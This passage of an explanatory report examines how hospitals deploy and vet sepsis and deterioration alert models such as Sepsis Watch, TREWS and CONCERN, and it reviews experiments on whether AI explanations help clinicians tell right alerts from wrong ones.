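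Under this view, the hospital needs evidence that the model performs well, but it also needs to give nurses someone to call, which even excellent test results don't guarantee.

A hospital can also notice changes that one nurse can't. Suppose the share of alerts that are right falls from 30% to 20% after a software update. A nurse who handles ten alerts would see about two right ones instead of three, but she would see two or fewer 38% of the time even if nothing had changed. The hospital sees all 135 alerts, of which 27 are right instead of about 40. If the model were working as before, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time.

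### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch is a well-documented example. An earlier warning system there produced a pop-up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 front-line physicians proposed another attempt. A team of nurses, physicians, statisticians and engineers spent a year defining the problem, a year building and testing the software, and six months fitting it into the hospital's records and routines.

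The model combines a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements in sequence, with a statistical method that handles gaps between them. Every hour, it estimates the probability that a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Nobody can reliably trace how it turns inputs into a score, and the team made no deliberate effort to explain its output.

The alerts went to nurses on the rapid response team, who monitored the emergency department remotely on an iPad. A patient with an estimated risk above 60% appeared on a red card, and one who already met the sepsis criteria appeared on a black card. The positive predictive value at the 60% threshold was 20%. For each red or black card, the nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse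 tracked the recommended tests and drugs until they were complete. Otherwise, she moved the patient to a list of screened cases. The nurse could not diagnose sepsis, and the physician did not see the app.

According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, 14 patients met the criteria and 7 were at high risk on an average day in the six-month pilot. That is few enough patients for a nurse to discuss by phone.

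Before the launch, the team compared the model with other methods on Duke's past patients and reviewed charts to choose the threshold. It then ran the system silently for three months, giving access only to four clinicians who had helped design it. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board and talked openly about switching the system off if care didn't improve. A committee of nursing, medical and technical leaders met every month. The developers stayed responsible for the model after launch and displayed the app and its scores on a screen in their office.

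### A one-page label

Duke also gave staff a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", with sections like those on a drug label. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, trace the idea to a question about another model. A team had built that model to estimate, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital, so that staff could discuss palliative care earlier. Someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team saw the danger only when they remembered the pneumonia model and its low scores for patients with asthma.

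The Sepsis Watch sheet included the following:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | Estimates the probability that a patient will meet sepsis criteria within four hours. |
| Performance | AUROC of 0.88 on patients from 2014–2015 and 0.94 on emergency visits in 2018. Results from live use still to come. |
| Directions | Use it to choose patients for further assessment, together with a physical examination. Test it on local patients first. |
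| Warnings | Not a diagnosis. Not for intensive care without further evaluation. Built to identify the first episode of sepsis in a stay. Gives no reason for a high score. |
| When to stop | Staff raise concerns about its use, or its performance deteriorates. |

The last row is especially useful because the Epic briefs that Lu and colleagues read almost never included such a warning. The performance row is much less useful because, as Sendak, Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the AUROC does not help a clinician who has just received an alert decide what to do. "One red card in five is right" would have been more helpful, and a later version of the label does include the positive predictive value.

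The label's designers also say that it still needs rigorous testing, so it isn't clear whether nurses read it or how much they learn from it. Clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) preferred such information inside the software, where they could see it whenever they used the model. They also recommended practice sessions.

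### The nurse as the explanation

Physicians at Duke asked for reasons anyway. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Some physicians had asked the nurses why the app rated a patient as high risk when he didn't look septic, and the nurses didn't know. Dina Sarro, one of Duke's nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

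The nurses began reading the patient's chart before they called, a step the designers hadn't planned. One nurse said she opened a call by mentioning the patient's cough and the tests and antibiotics the physician had already ordered, to show that she had looked into the case. Nurses also grouped patients by area of the department to make fewer calls, avoided calling during shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

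In effect, the nurse explained each alert by describing the patient instead of the model, which was probably more useful to the physician. But Duke is a poor example of clinicians accepting unexplained alerts, because the physicians received each alert with a colleague's summary. Sendak and colleagues concede much of this, concluding that clinical decisions need explanations even though model outputs don't, and that turning an output into a decision takes a lot of labour.

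Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this labour "repair work" and describe it as often hidden and undervalued. Sepsis Watch had upset the usual relationship between nurses and doctors. Nurses now had to ring physicians they might never have met, about patients they hadn't seen, to raise a diagnosis the physicians considered themselves good at making. Data & Society, which published the study, notes that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules and asked how physicians were doing to gauge their moods.

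It also takes time. If reading a chart and making a call took ten minutes, 21 patients would take up three and a half hours of an experienced nurse's day. A hospital that bought the model without setting aside those hours might get much worse results. Several of the nurses enjoyed the role, though, and one welcomed the chance to use her mind in a different way.

The physicians were less enthusiastic. One complained that the calls interrupted his work and told him nothing new. Another said that whenever she ordered blood cultures, she would get a Sepsis Watch call an hour later. If she was right, the model's score partly reflected her own suspicion, as did the score from Epic's first sepsis model, which took antibiotics into account. The AUROCs on the label wouldn't have revealed this. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or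 started treatment. This removed some of the pointless calls but didn't change the score.

The people who built Sepsis Watch also wrote much of this evidence, and four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped develop the tool. Neither account reports whether fewer patients died.

### TREWS and the three-hour window

Johns Hopkins University has published mortality results for its own sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals (HealthDay, 2022). The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert flagged before anyone started antibiotics.

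Adams and colleagues compared patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours with those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the share who died in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) also cites this figure. Among patients whom the system had also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022). If prompt confirmation caused the whole 3.3-point difference, it would have saved about one life for every 30 patients.

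However, all of these patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones, not TREWS with no TREWS. It also wasn't randomised. A physician may confirm an alert quickly when a patient has textbook signs of sepsis and slowly when the signs are confusing, and the confusing case may be more dangerous however fast the response is. A slow confirmation may also mean that the ward was too busy to do anything quickly. On the other hand, the sickest patients may get the fastest attention, which would make prompt confirmation look less helpful than it was. Adjustment can account for these differences only to the extent that they were recorded.

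The result still gives a hospital a good reason to measure how quickly staff respond to alerts, as well as how accurate the alerts are. At these five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 73% of all alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. Few other studies would help a hospital vet models by their effect on patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three, including the TREWS study, measured clinical results rather than accuracy alone.

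The hospitals' vetting of TREWS was not fully independent. Bayesian Health, a company spun off from Johns Hopkins, led and managed the deployment at every site, according to a 2022 Medical Xpress report, and several of the outcome study's authors disclosed financial ties to the company.

### Trust without following the calculation

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. None fully understood the machine learning behind it. Some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's old alert had done. The clinicians didn't think following the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions.

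Staff came to trust TREWS in other ways, by watching what happened to patients after alerts, listening to colleagues and department heads who recommended it, and reading about how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the ones he treated. Staff could also ask the developers questions and request changes to the display and the alerts' sensitivity.

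This gives some support to institutional vetting, but TREWS did offer an explanation. Its page listed the patient's measurements and starred the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced one value at a time with the population average and ranked the values by how much the predicted risk changed. If replacing a heart rate of 120 with the average cut the predicted risk from 40% to 22%, heart rate would probably get a star. This method is simpler than SHAP. Clinicians had little time to explore such features, but the interviews can't show how they would have felt about a score with no explanation.

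TREWS also triggered an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, because clinicians had asked for something they could verify. A physician who went to the bedside would usually find a reason for concern. Duke's model made predictions up to four hours ahead, when a patient might still seem well, and those were the patients physicians asked for reasons about. Caregivers may need an explanation less when they can confirm an alert by looking at the patient, but waiting for visible signs delays the warning.

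Henry and colleagues asked the clinicians what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared. The clinicians mentioned clinical trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis.

The interviews measured how people felt about TREWS, not whether they followed the right alerts. Data from the five hospitals don't show whether they did, either. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, which is high for a sepsis alert, but physicians who trust the system more may be more likely to confirm what it suggests.

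### CONCERN, a score built on nurses' charting

Nurses often chart differently when a patient worries them. They may take vital signs more often than scheduled, add a comment or withhold a dose. A system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) uses these changes to rate a patient's risk of deterioration as green, yellow or red, and shows the rating to the whole team. It is designed to capture nurses' worry, which the Australian deterioration models may have captured by accident through the number of recorded vital signs.

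Rossetti and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested CONCERN in a year-long randomised trial with 60,893 hospital stays. They assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems either to use CONCERN or to continue with usual care. At any given point during their stay, patients in the CONCERN units had a 36% lower risk of death (confidence interval 22% to 47%). Their stays were 11% shorter and their risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, but they were 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, perhaps because staff recognised earlier which patients needed to go.

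This trial is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. But 36% is a relative reduction, and most patients on these wards would have survived anyway, so the absolute reduction was far smaller. The effect is also surprisingly large for a coloured rating, and the trial is worth repeating elsewhere before other hospitals rely on the result. It compared CONCERN with usual care, so it didn't test whether giving reasons for the rating would have helped.

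A hospital that adopted CONCERN would need to teach staff that its ratings depend partly on how often nurses check patients and chart. If a worried nurse checks a patient more often and the rating turns yellow, she or a physician may mistake the rating for an independent second opinion. On a short-staffed night, a patient could look safer only because nurses had less time to chart. The hospital could look for this problem by comparing ratings from well-staffed and badly staffed shifts.

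### When a nurse doubts an approved alert

A hospital's approval of a model can make its alerts harder to question, because a nurse who thinks an alert is wrong is also disagreeing with the committee that approved the model. Scientific American describes nurses who saw how an imperfect product could become policy that they then had to deal with. Some of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed feared that their coworkers would let the tool decide and stop assessing patients. Several also feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed.

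Supporters of vetting can reply that a good institution treats these doubts as information about the model. Duke's label makes staff concerns a reason to stop using Sepsis Watch. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke also invited users to help design the evaluation that would help it decide whether to keep the tool. TREWS let physicians dismiss or pause an alert and had a button for sending feedback.

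A button for reporting mistakes is useful only if someone reads and answers the reports. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they just picked a plausible reason for an override, which gave their hospitals worthless data. If the nurse in the physiotherapy case reports that the patient had just been on the stairs, and hears a week later that staff will now wait before taking vital signs, she is much more likely to report the next mistake.

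In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They found that trust and accountability rested largely with institutions, but clinicians reported limited legal, organisational and structural support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. This is unfair to the caregiver, who relies on the hospital's approval when she follows an alert but is left largely on her own if it is wrong.

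Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the study suggests that a hospital can take over deciding whether to trust a model without taking on the work that should come with that decision. Whether the hospital also has to pay when a patient suffers harm is a separate legal question. Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. A label written only by developers may therefore give nurses information they didn't ask for.

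### Hospitals without a data science team

Duke's hospital has more than 1,000 beds, and the health system paid for two and a half years of work on Sepsis Watch. Few hospitals could do the same. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias.

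Care homes have even fewer resources, and too few cases to test a model alone. But small providers could share the work. A regional health authority or a chain of care homes could test one model for all its sites, and larger hospitals could publish their results. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how Valan and colleagues tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. Such a test can show whether the model identifies the right patients, but not who will answer the phone at a place with no rapid response team.

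For a home-care worker, a shared phone line may be the more valuable half of the arrangement. One experienced nurse could take calls about alerts from dozens of homes. The worker could tell the nurse that the client seems normal or has been confused since breakfast, and they could decide together whether to call an ambulance. This would make use of what the worker knows about the client without expecting her to judge the model.

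### Vetting a model someone else built

Duke, Johns Hopkins and the CONCERN researchers all studied models they had developed themselves. They had the training data and the code, and could easily ask the developers questions. Most hospitals buy their models, and a vendor may refuse to share how it built one.

A hospital can still test such a model from the outside, using the scores, the times of the alerts and the patients' outcomes, all of which should be in its own records. The Michigan researchers found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model this way. But a hospital that doesn't know which patients the vendor trained the model on can't easily predict where it will fail, and may discover a failure only after it happens.

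The obvious remedy is to refuse to buy any model that lacks documentation. A large health system can insist on documentation and on notice before the vendor changes the model, but a rural hospital that gets its sepsis alert bundled with its records software has little bargaining power. American federal rules have required some of this documentation, but regulators have moved to repeal the requirement.

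### What governance guidance asks for

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. It is voluntary and has seven elements:

- a written policy and a governance structure for AI
- protection of patients' privacy, and openness with patients about AI
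- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety incidents
- assessment of risks and bias
- education and training for staff

Case-level explanation isn't one of the seven. For a sepsis alert, a hospital following the guidance would put someone in charge of the model, ask how the vendor tested it, check its performance on local patients before and after launch, and teach nurses what it can and can't do. This is close to what Duke did, though the guidance leaves most details to the hospital. For example, the guidance doesn't set a minimum positive predictive value for alerts or a maximum number per shift.

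The incident reports could help with the problem of small numbers. If ten hospitals each saw one patient harmed after the same kind of missed alert, each might miss the pattern, but an organisation that received all ten reports could recognise it. However, reporting is voluntary, and hospitals that monitor their models badly will detect fewer incidents to report. Reporting is also too slow to help the nurse who doubts an alert at 3 a.m., and a hospital could meet all seven elements on paper without having anyone for her to ring.

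## Whether explanations help caregivers tell right alerts from wrong ones

The four views differ on whether explanations improve caregivers' decisions, whether an explanation is true to the model, and who is best placed to check the model. People who want an explanation with every alert expect the caregiver to use it well. Rudin doubts that an explanation added afterwards can be accurate enough to rely on, and supporters of testing or vetting would leave the checking to researchers or the hospital. Experiments can measure how explanations affect caregivers' decisions. Researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, show only some of those people an explanation, and record which advice they follow.

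An explanation helps with sorting only if caregivers then follow right alerts more often relative to wrong ones. Let *r* be the share of right alerts that they follow and *w* the share of wrong ones. In the hospital with 40 right alerts and 95 wrong ones, the share of followed alerts that are right is

$$\frac{40r}{40r + 95w}$$

If *r* and *w* are equal, the result is 30%, however much staff trust the system. The result improves on 30% only if *r* is greater than *w*.

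### How well nurses sorted advice

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both shares in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made the recommendation wrong in 11 of them. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it was right, and gained or lost 10 points.

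| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendation** | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| **Wrong recommendation** | 374 | 374 | 748 |

Participants followed 84% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so they were 1.67 times as likely to follow advice when it was right. If ward nurses followed the 135 alerts at the same rates, they would act on about 33 right ones and 47 or 48 wrong ones. About 41% of the alerts they followed would be right, compared with 30% of all the alerts, but they would dismiss alerts for seven patients who were deteriorating.

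Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers among the 112 rejections, 26 of them for right advice. Without the missing answers, participants followed 87% of the right advice and 52% of the wrong advice. The ratio is still about 1.7, so counting missing answers as rejections made participants look more sceptical than they were but hardly changed how well they seemed to tell right advice from wrong.

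Participants trusted the wrong advice less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before anyone told them it was wrong, but they still accepted half of it. This is probably because they could trust advice to varying degrees but had to either accept or reject it. In Choudhury and colleagues' statistical model, a nurse's trust in an easier case was about 4.8 for right advice and 4.0 for wrong advice. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, many people would still have trusted the wrong advice enough to accept it. These are group averages, though, so they don't show that any one nurse noticed an error and accepted the advice anyway.

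Feedback after every case didn't obviously help either. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the fifth, but the acceptance rate for all wrong recommendations was 50%, which means participants accepted the later wrong ones more often. Those later cases may have been harder to judge, so this doesn't prove that people failed to learn.

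Participants lost 10 points for accepting wrong advice and the same for rejecting right advice. On a ward, though, a quick check after a false alert does far less harm than dismissing a right one. A nurse who follows half of the false alerts may therefore be making a sensible choice, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to automation bias.

The task was also unusual for the nurses, who don't normally make primary-care diagnoses. The results show how people sorted advice and how far their actions departed from their stated trust. They don't show whether explaining the advice would have helped, because everyone got the same kind of recommendation.

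### Heatmaps that showed the flaw

The best-known experiment that did vary explanations is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest x-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with it, and for three of those six the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians saw only the model's predictions, and the others also saw an explanation.

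The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its predictions were explained with heatmaps, coloured overlays on the x-ray marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. The heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, so an attentive clinician could in principle have seen that something was wrong.

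| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points from a baseline of 73%. Heatmaps recovered about two of those points, but even that could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Heatmaps might therefore recover a good part of the lost accuracy, but they are unlikely to recover all of it.

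This finding gives reason to doubt that clinicians will use explanations to catch a faulty model. But accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both kinds of model, so the finding doesn't support Ghassemi's concern that explanations make matters worse.

The format may be part of the problem. A heatmap shows *where* the model found something but not *what* it found. A clinician who sees colour over the collarbone has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age is driving the prediction. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A list that read "age 84: +30" would need much less interpretation and might have exposed the bias more often, though the experiment didn't test that.

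### Fluent text and untrained readers

Language models can write explanations that anyone can read, and their effect on people without medical training is worrying. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. (*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures.)

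Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without AI. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. The others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change in accuracy when AI was wrong |
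|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Across the two columns, each display that brought a larger gain from right advice also brought a larger loss from wrong advice. People followed the AI more often, whether or not its advice was right.

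The written explanations still did best overall, with a gain of 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. With less reliable advice the result would change. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If *q* is the share of advice that is right, its overall effect in points is

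$$4.8q - 6.5(1 - q)$$

This is zero when *q* is about 58%. Below that, people would do better without the written explanation. At 30%, the share of right alerts in the hospital example, they would lose about three points.

That figure is only a rough guide, because people who got wrong advice 70% of the time would soon become suspicious, and a false alert is not the same as a wrong diagnosis. The extra loss from written explanations is also uncertain. It was 4.8 points after statistical adjustment, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3. Still, most experiments use advice that is usually right, while most risk alerts are wrong, so an explanation that improves results in an experiment by making people more compliant could do harm on a ward.

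The written explanations rarely invented signs, but they often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation wrongly said the mole met criteria for melanoma, such as "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Such a mistake sounds plausible to someone without medical training. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might mislead fewer people.

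A home-care worker with no clinical training is probably closer to these participants than to a physician. Knowing the client would help her reject a text that wrongly called the client "unusually drowsy", but it wouldn't help her judge whether a blood marker "suggests early infection".

### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians and reached a more encouraging conclusion, that physicians benefit from AI and resist its mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* similarly reports that the effect shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

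One study gave physicians a difficult diagnostic task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and typed in up to three diagnoses. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with it.

But someone who is right 11.5% of the time has very little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her score doesn't change, so the experiment would count her as unaffected by the bad advice even though she followed it.

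The same problem affects the count of "deferential" participants, whom Xu and colleagues define as those who got no case right when the AI was wrong. A physician usually faced two or three such cases. One who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two cases wrong, and so would probably count as deferential. Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students, who were more often deferential than the physicians, and take this as a sign that expertise protects people. It may well do so, but students who simply knew less dermatology would also have failed more of these cases.

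Physicians gained less from the written explanations (17.7 points) than from the prediction alone (25.8 points), though this difference could be due to chance. The explanations did seem to give them a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. For a nurse deciding whether to call someone, knowing when to doubt her own judgement could be valuable even if that judgement is no more accurate.

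### Sepsis cases with deliberate errors

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) studied a tool that predicts the risk of sepsis, which is closer to a risk alert than skin photographs or x-rays are. The 17 participants were six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four other health professionals. Each judged three patients with a static display, which listed the important factors and a short clinical interpretation, and three with an interactive display, which let them query the model in several ways. One prediction in each set of three was deliberately wrong.

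Participants moved towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy afterwards was 72.5% with the static display and 74.5% with the interactive one, a difference of one decision out of 51. They found the static display quicker and easier to use.

The difference between the displays was larger for wrong predictions. With the static display, 65% of participants showed what Fredriksdotter and colleagues call appropriate skepticism, compared with 47% with the interactive one. The figure was 86% with both displays for participants with intensive care experience, but for the rest it was 50% with the static display and 20% with the interactive one. These percentages are consistent with a group of seven experienced and ten less experienced participants, in which case the whole difference comes from three people.

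Participants' confidence rose after they used the interactive display, without a matching gain in accuracy. A novice who can explore a model at length may plausibly find more and more reasons to agree with it. But three people are too few to base a purchasing decision on, and both displays gave explanations, so we don't know how the same clinicians would have handled a score alone.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a more realistic experiment, set in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, then saw an AI's recommended doses. Each physician treated six patients, and for two of them the recommendation was dangerously high or low.

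The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They therefore let through safe advice at more than four times the rate of unsafe advice, far better than the ratio of 1.67 in Choudhury and colleagues' study. But anyone who prescribes a drug every week can see that an extreme dose is wrong, while a false alert about a feverish patient with a fast pulse is hard to tell from a correct one. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones, a sensible response to doubtful advice. The "nurse" also tried to change physicians' minds and persuaded two, both junior, to accept an unsafe recommendation.

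*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from gaze-tracking glasses worn by 19 physicians in what appears to be the same simulation. The AI screen showed four explanations at once, including a list of important factors and examples from the training data. Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 for safe advice. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

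Nagendran and colleagues found no clear sign that physicians studied explanations harder when the advice looked odd, as one would expect if they used the explanations to find out what was wrong with it. The physicians may have rejected the unsafe doses simply because they knew what a reasonable dose was. The explanations they rated as useful also weren't the ones they looked at most, so their opinions were no guide to how they used them.

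### Why the reviews disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. A second review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), sounds more positive. Of its 53 studies that featured explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits. The format of the explanation mattered in 22 of the 53, including at least seven that reported benefits, and some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance.

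The reviews disagree partly because they count different things. Strong and colleagues include studies where people found the AI easier to interpret, even if their decisions didn't improve. Many of the studies they cover also compare clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI. If the AI shows a heatmap alongside its prediction and accuracy rises, a review may credit the heatmap with an improvement that came from the prediction.

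An imaging review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study that measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the 0.8 points added with the heatmap could be chance. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would have reported that explainable AI improved accuracy by six points.

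Many studies don't measure whether decisions are correct. Hur and colleagues (2025) showed 63 physicians a result alone, with a SHAP explanation, or with both SHAP and a clinical reason, and measured how much they accepted the advice. On that measure, an explanation that persuaded physicians to accept bad advice would count as a success. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has a similar weakness. All the advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants more likely to accept it would have made them more accurate. The clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed also saw only correct alerts.

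Opinions are also easier to collect than decisions. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reviews what hospital staff say they want, including bar charts, factors in order of importance and risks in whole percentages. These requests are reasonable, and a display that confuses staff is unlikely to help. But the physicians in Nagendran's study rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, and their ratings didn't match what they looked at.

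The kind of explanation also matters. Some of the best results come from a system whose explanations use dermatologists' own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that these explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence, which by itself could be good or bad. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also measured accuracy, which for 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations of individual cases did better than general accounts of the model in the few studies that compared them, while two comparisons of different case-level methods found no difference in performance.

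The effect of expertise is less clear than the skin experiments suggest. Of the 17 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that compared how much experts and non-experts gained from AI, nine found similar gains, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Experts tended to trust AI less, and in two studies they were less likely to follow wrong advice. Because of this lower trust, a veteran nurse is less likely than a new one to be misled by a wrong alert, but also benefits less from a correct one.

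Time pressure should matter a great deal, but few studies have examined it. Jackson and colleagues found one experiment in which a time limit made clinicians' unaided diagnoses worse. With AI, clinicians under the limit did as well as those without one because they relied on its advice, which was good enough to justify that. A hurried nurse with an alert that is right 30% of the time would be relying on much weaker advice, and she would have less time to read the explanation that might warn her.

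In three studies in the same review, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after reading explanations of wrong advice, which is what supporters of explanation hope for. Whether a study finds an overall benefit depends partly on how much wrong advice the researchers included, which explains some of the conflict. If explanations made everyone follow all of the AI's advice, they would look helpful in a study where 90% of the advice was right and harmful in one where 30% was.

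### Stating uncertainty

A hospital could also help nurses sort alerts without explaining them, by showing how likely each alert is to be right. Nurses can read that number in a second. Suppose that 35 of the 135 alerts show an estimated risk of 60%, the other 100 show 19%, and these estimates are accurate. The first group contains 21 deteriorating patients and the second 19. A nurse who visits the 60% patients first will reach more than half of the deteriorating patients in about a quarter of the visits.

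Most models already calculate a numerical risk estimate, but an alert that shows only "high risk" leaves it out. The estimate has to be accurate at the hospital using it, however. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different health systems to catch the same share of patients, so the same score can mean different risks in different places.

There is little evidence that clinicians use these certainty figures well, and Jackson and colleagues found only two studies. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses, but performance fell when the AI was highly certain, possibly because people stopped checking. In the other, when the AI was uncertain, an explanation helped experts but not non-experts. This is only one experiment, but it suggests using the number to show caregivers how much to doubt an alert and the explanation to give experts something to investigate.

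### Warnings about likely errors

A system could also warn staff when an alert is likely to be wrong, for example because a blood test is old or the patient is unlike those in the training data. COMPOSER goes further and withholds the prediction in such cases, whereas a warning would leave the decision to the nurse.

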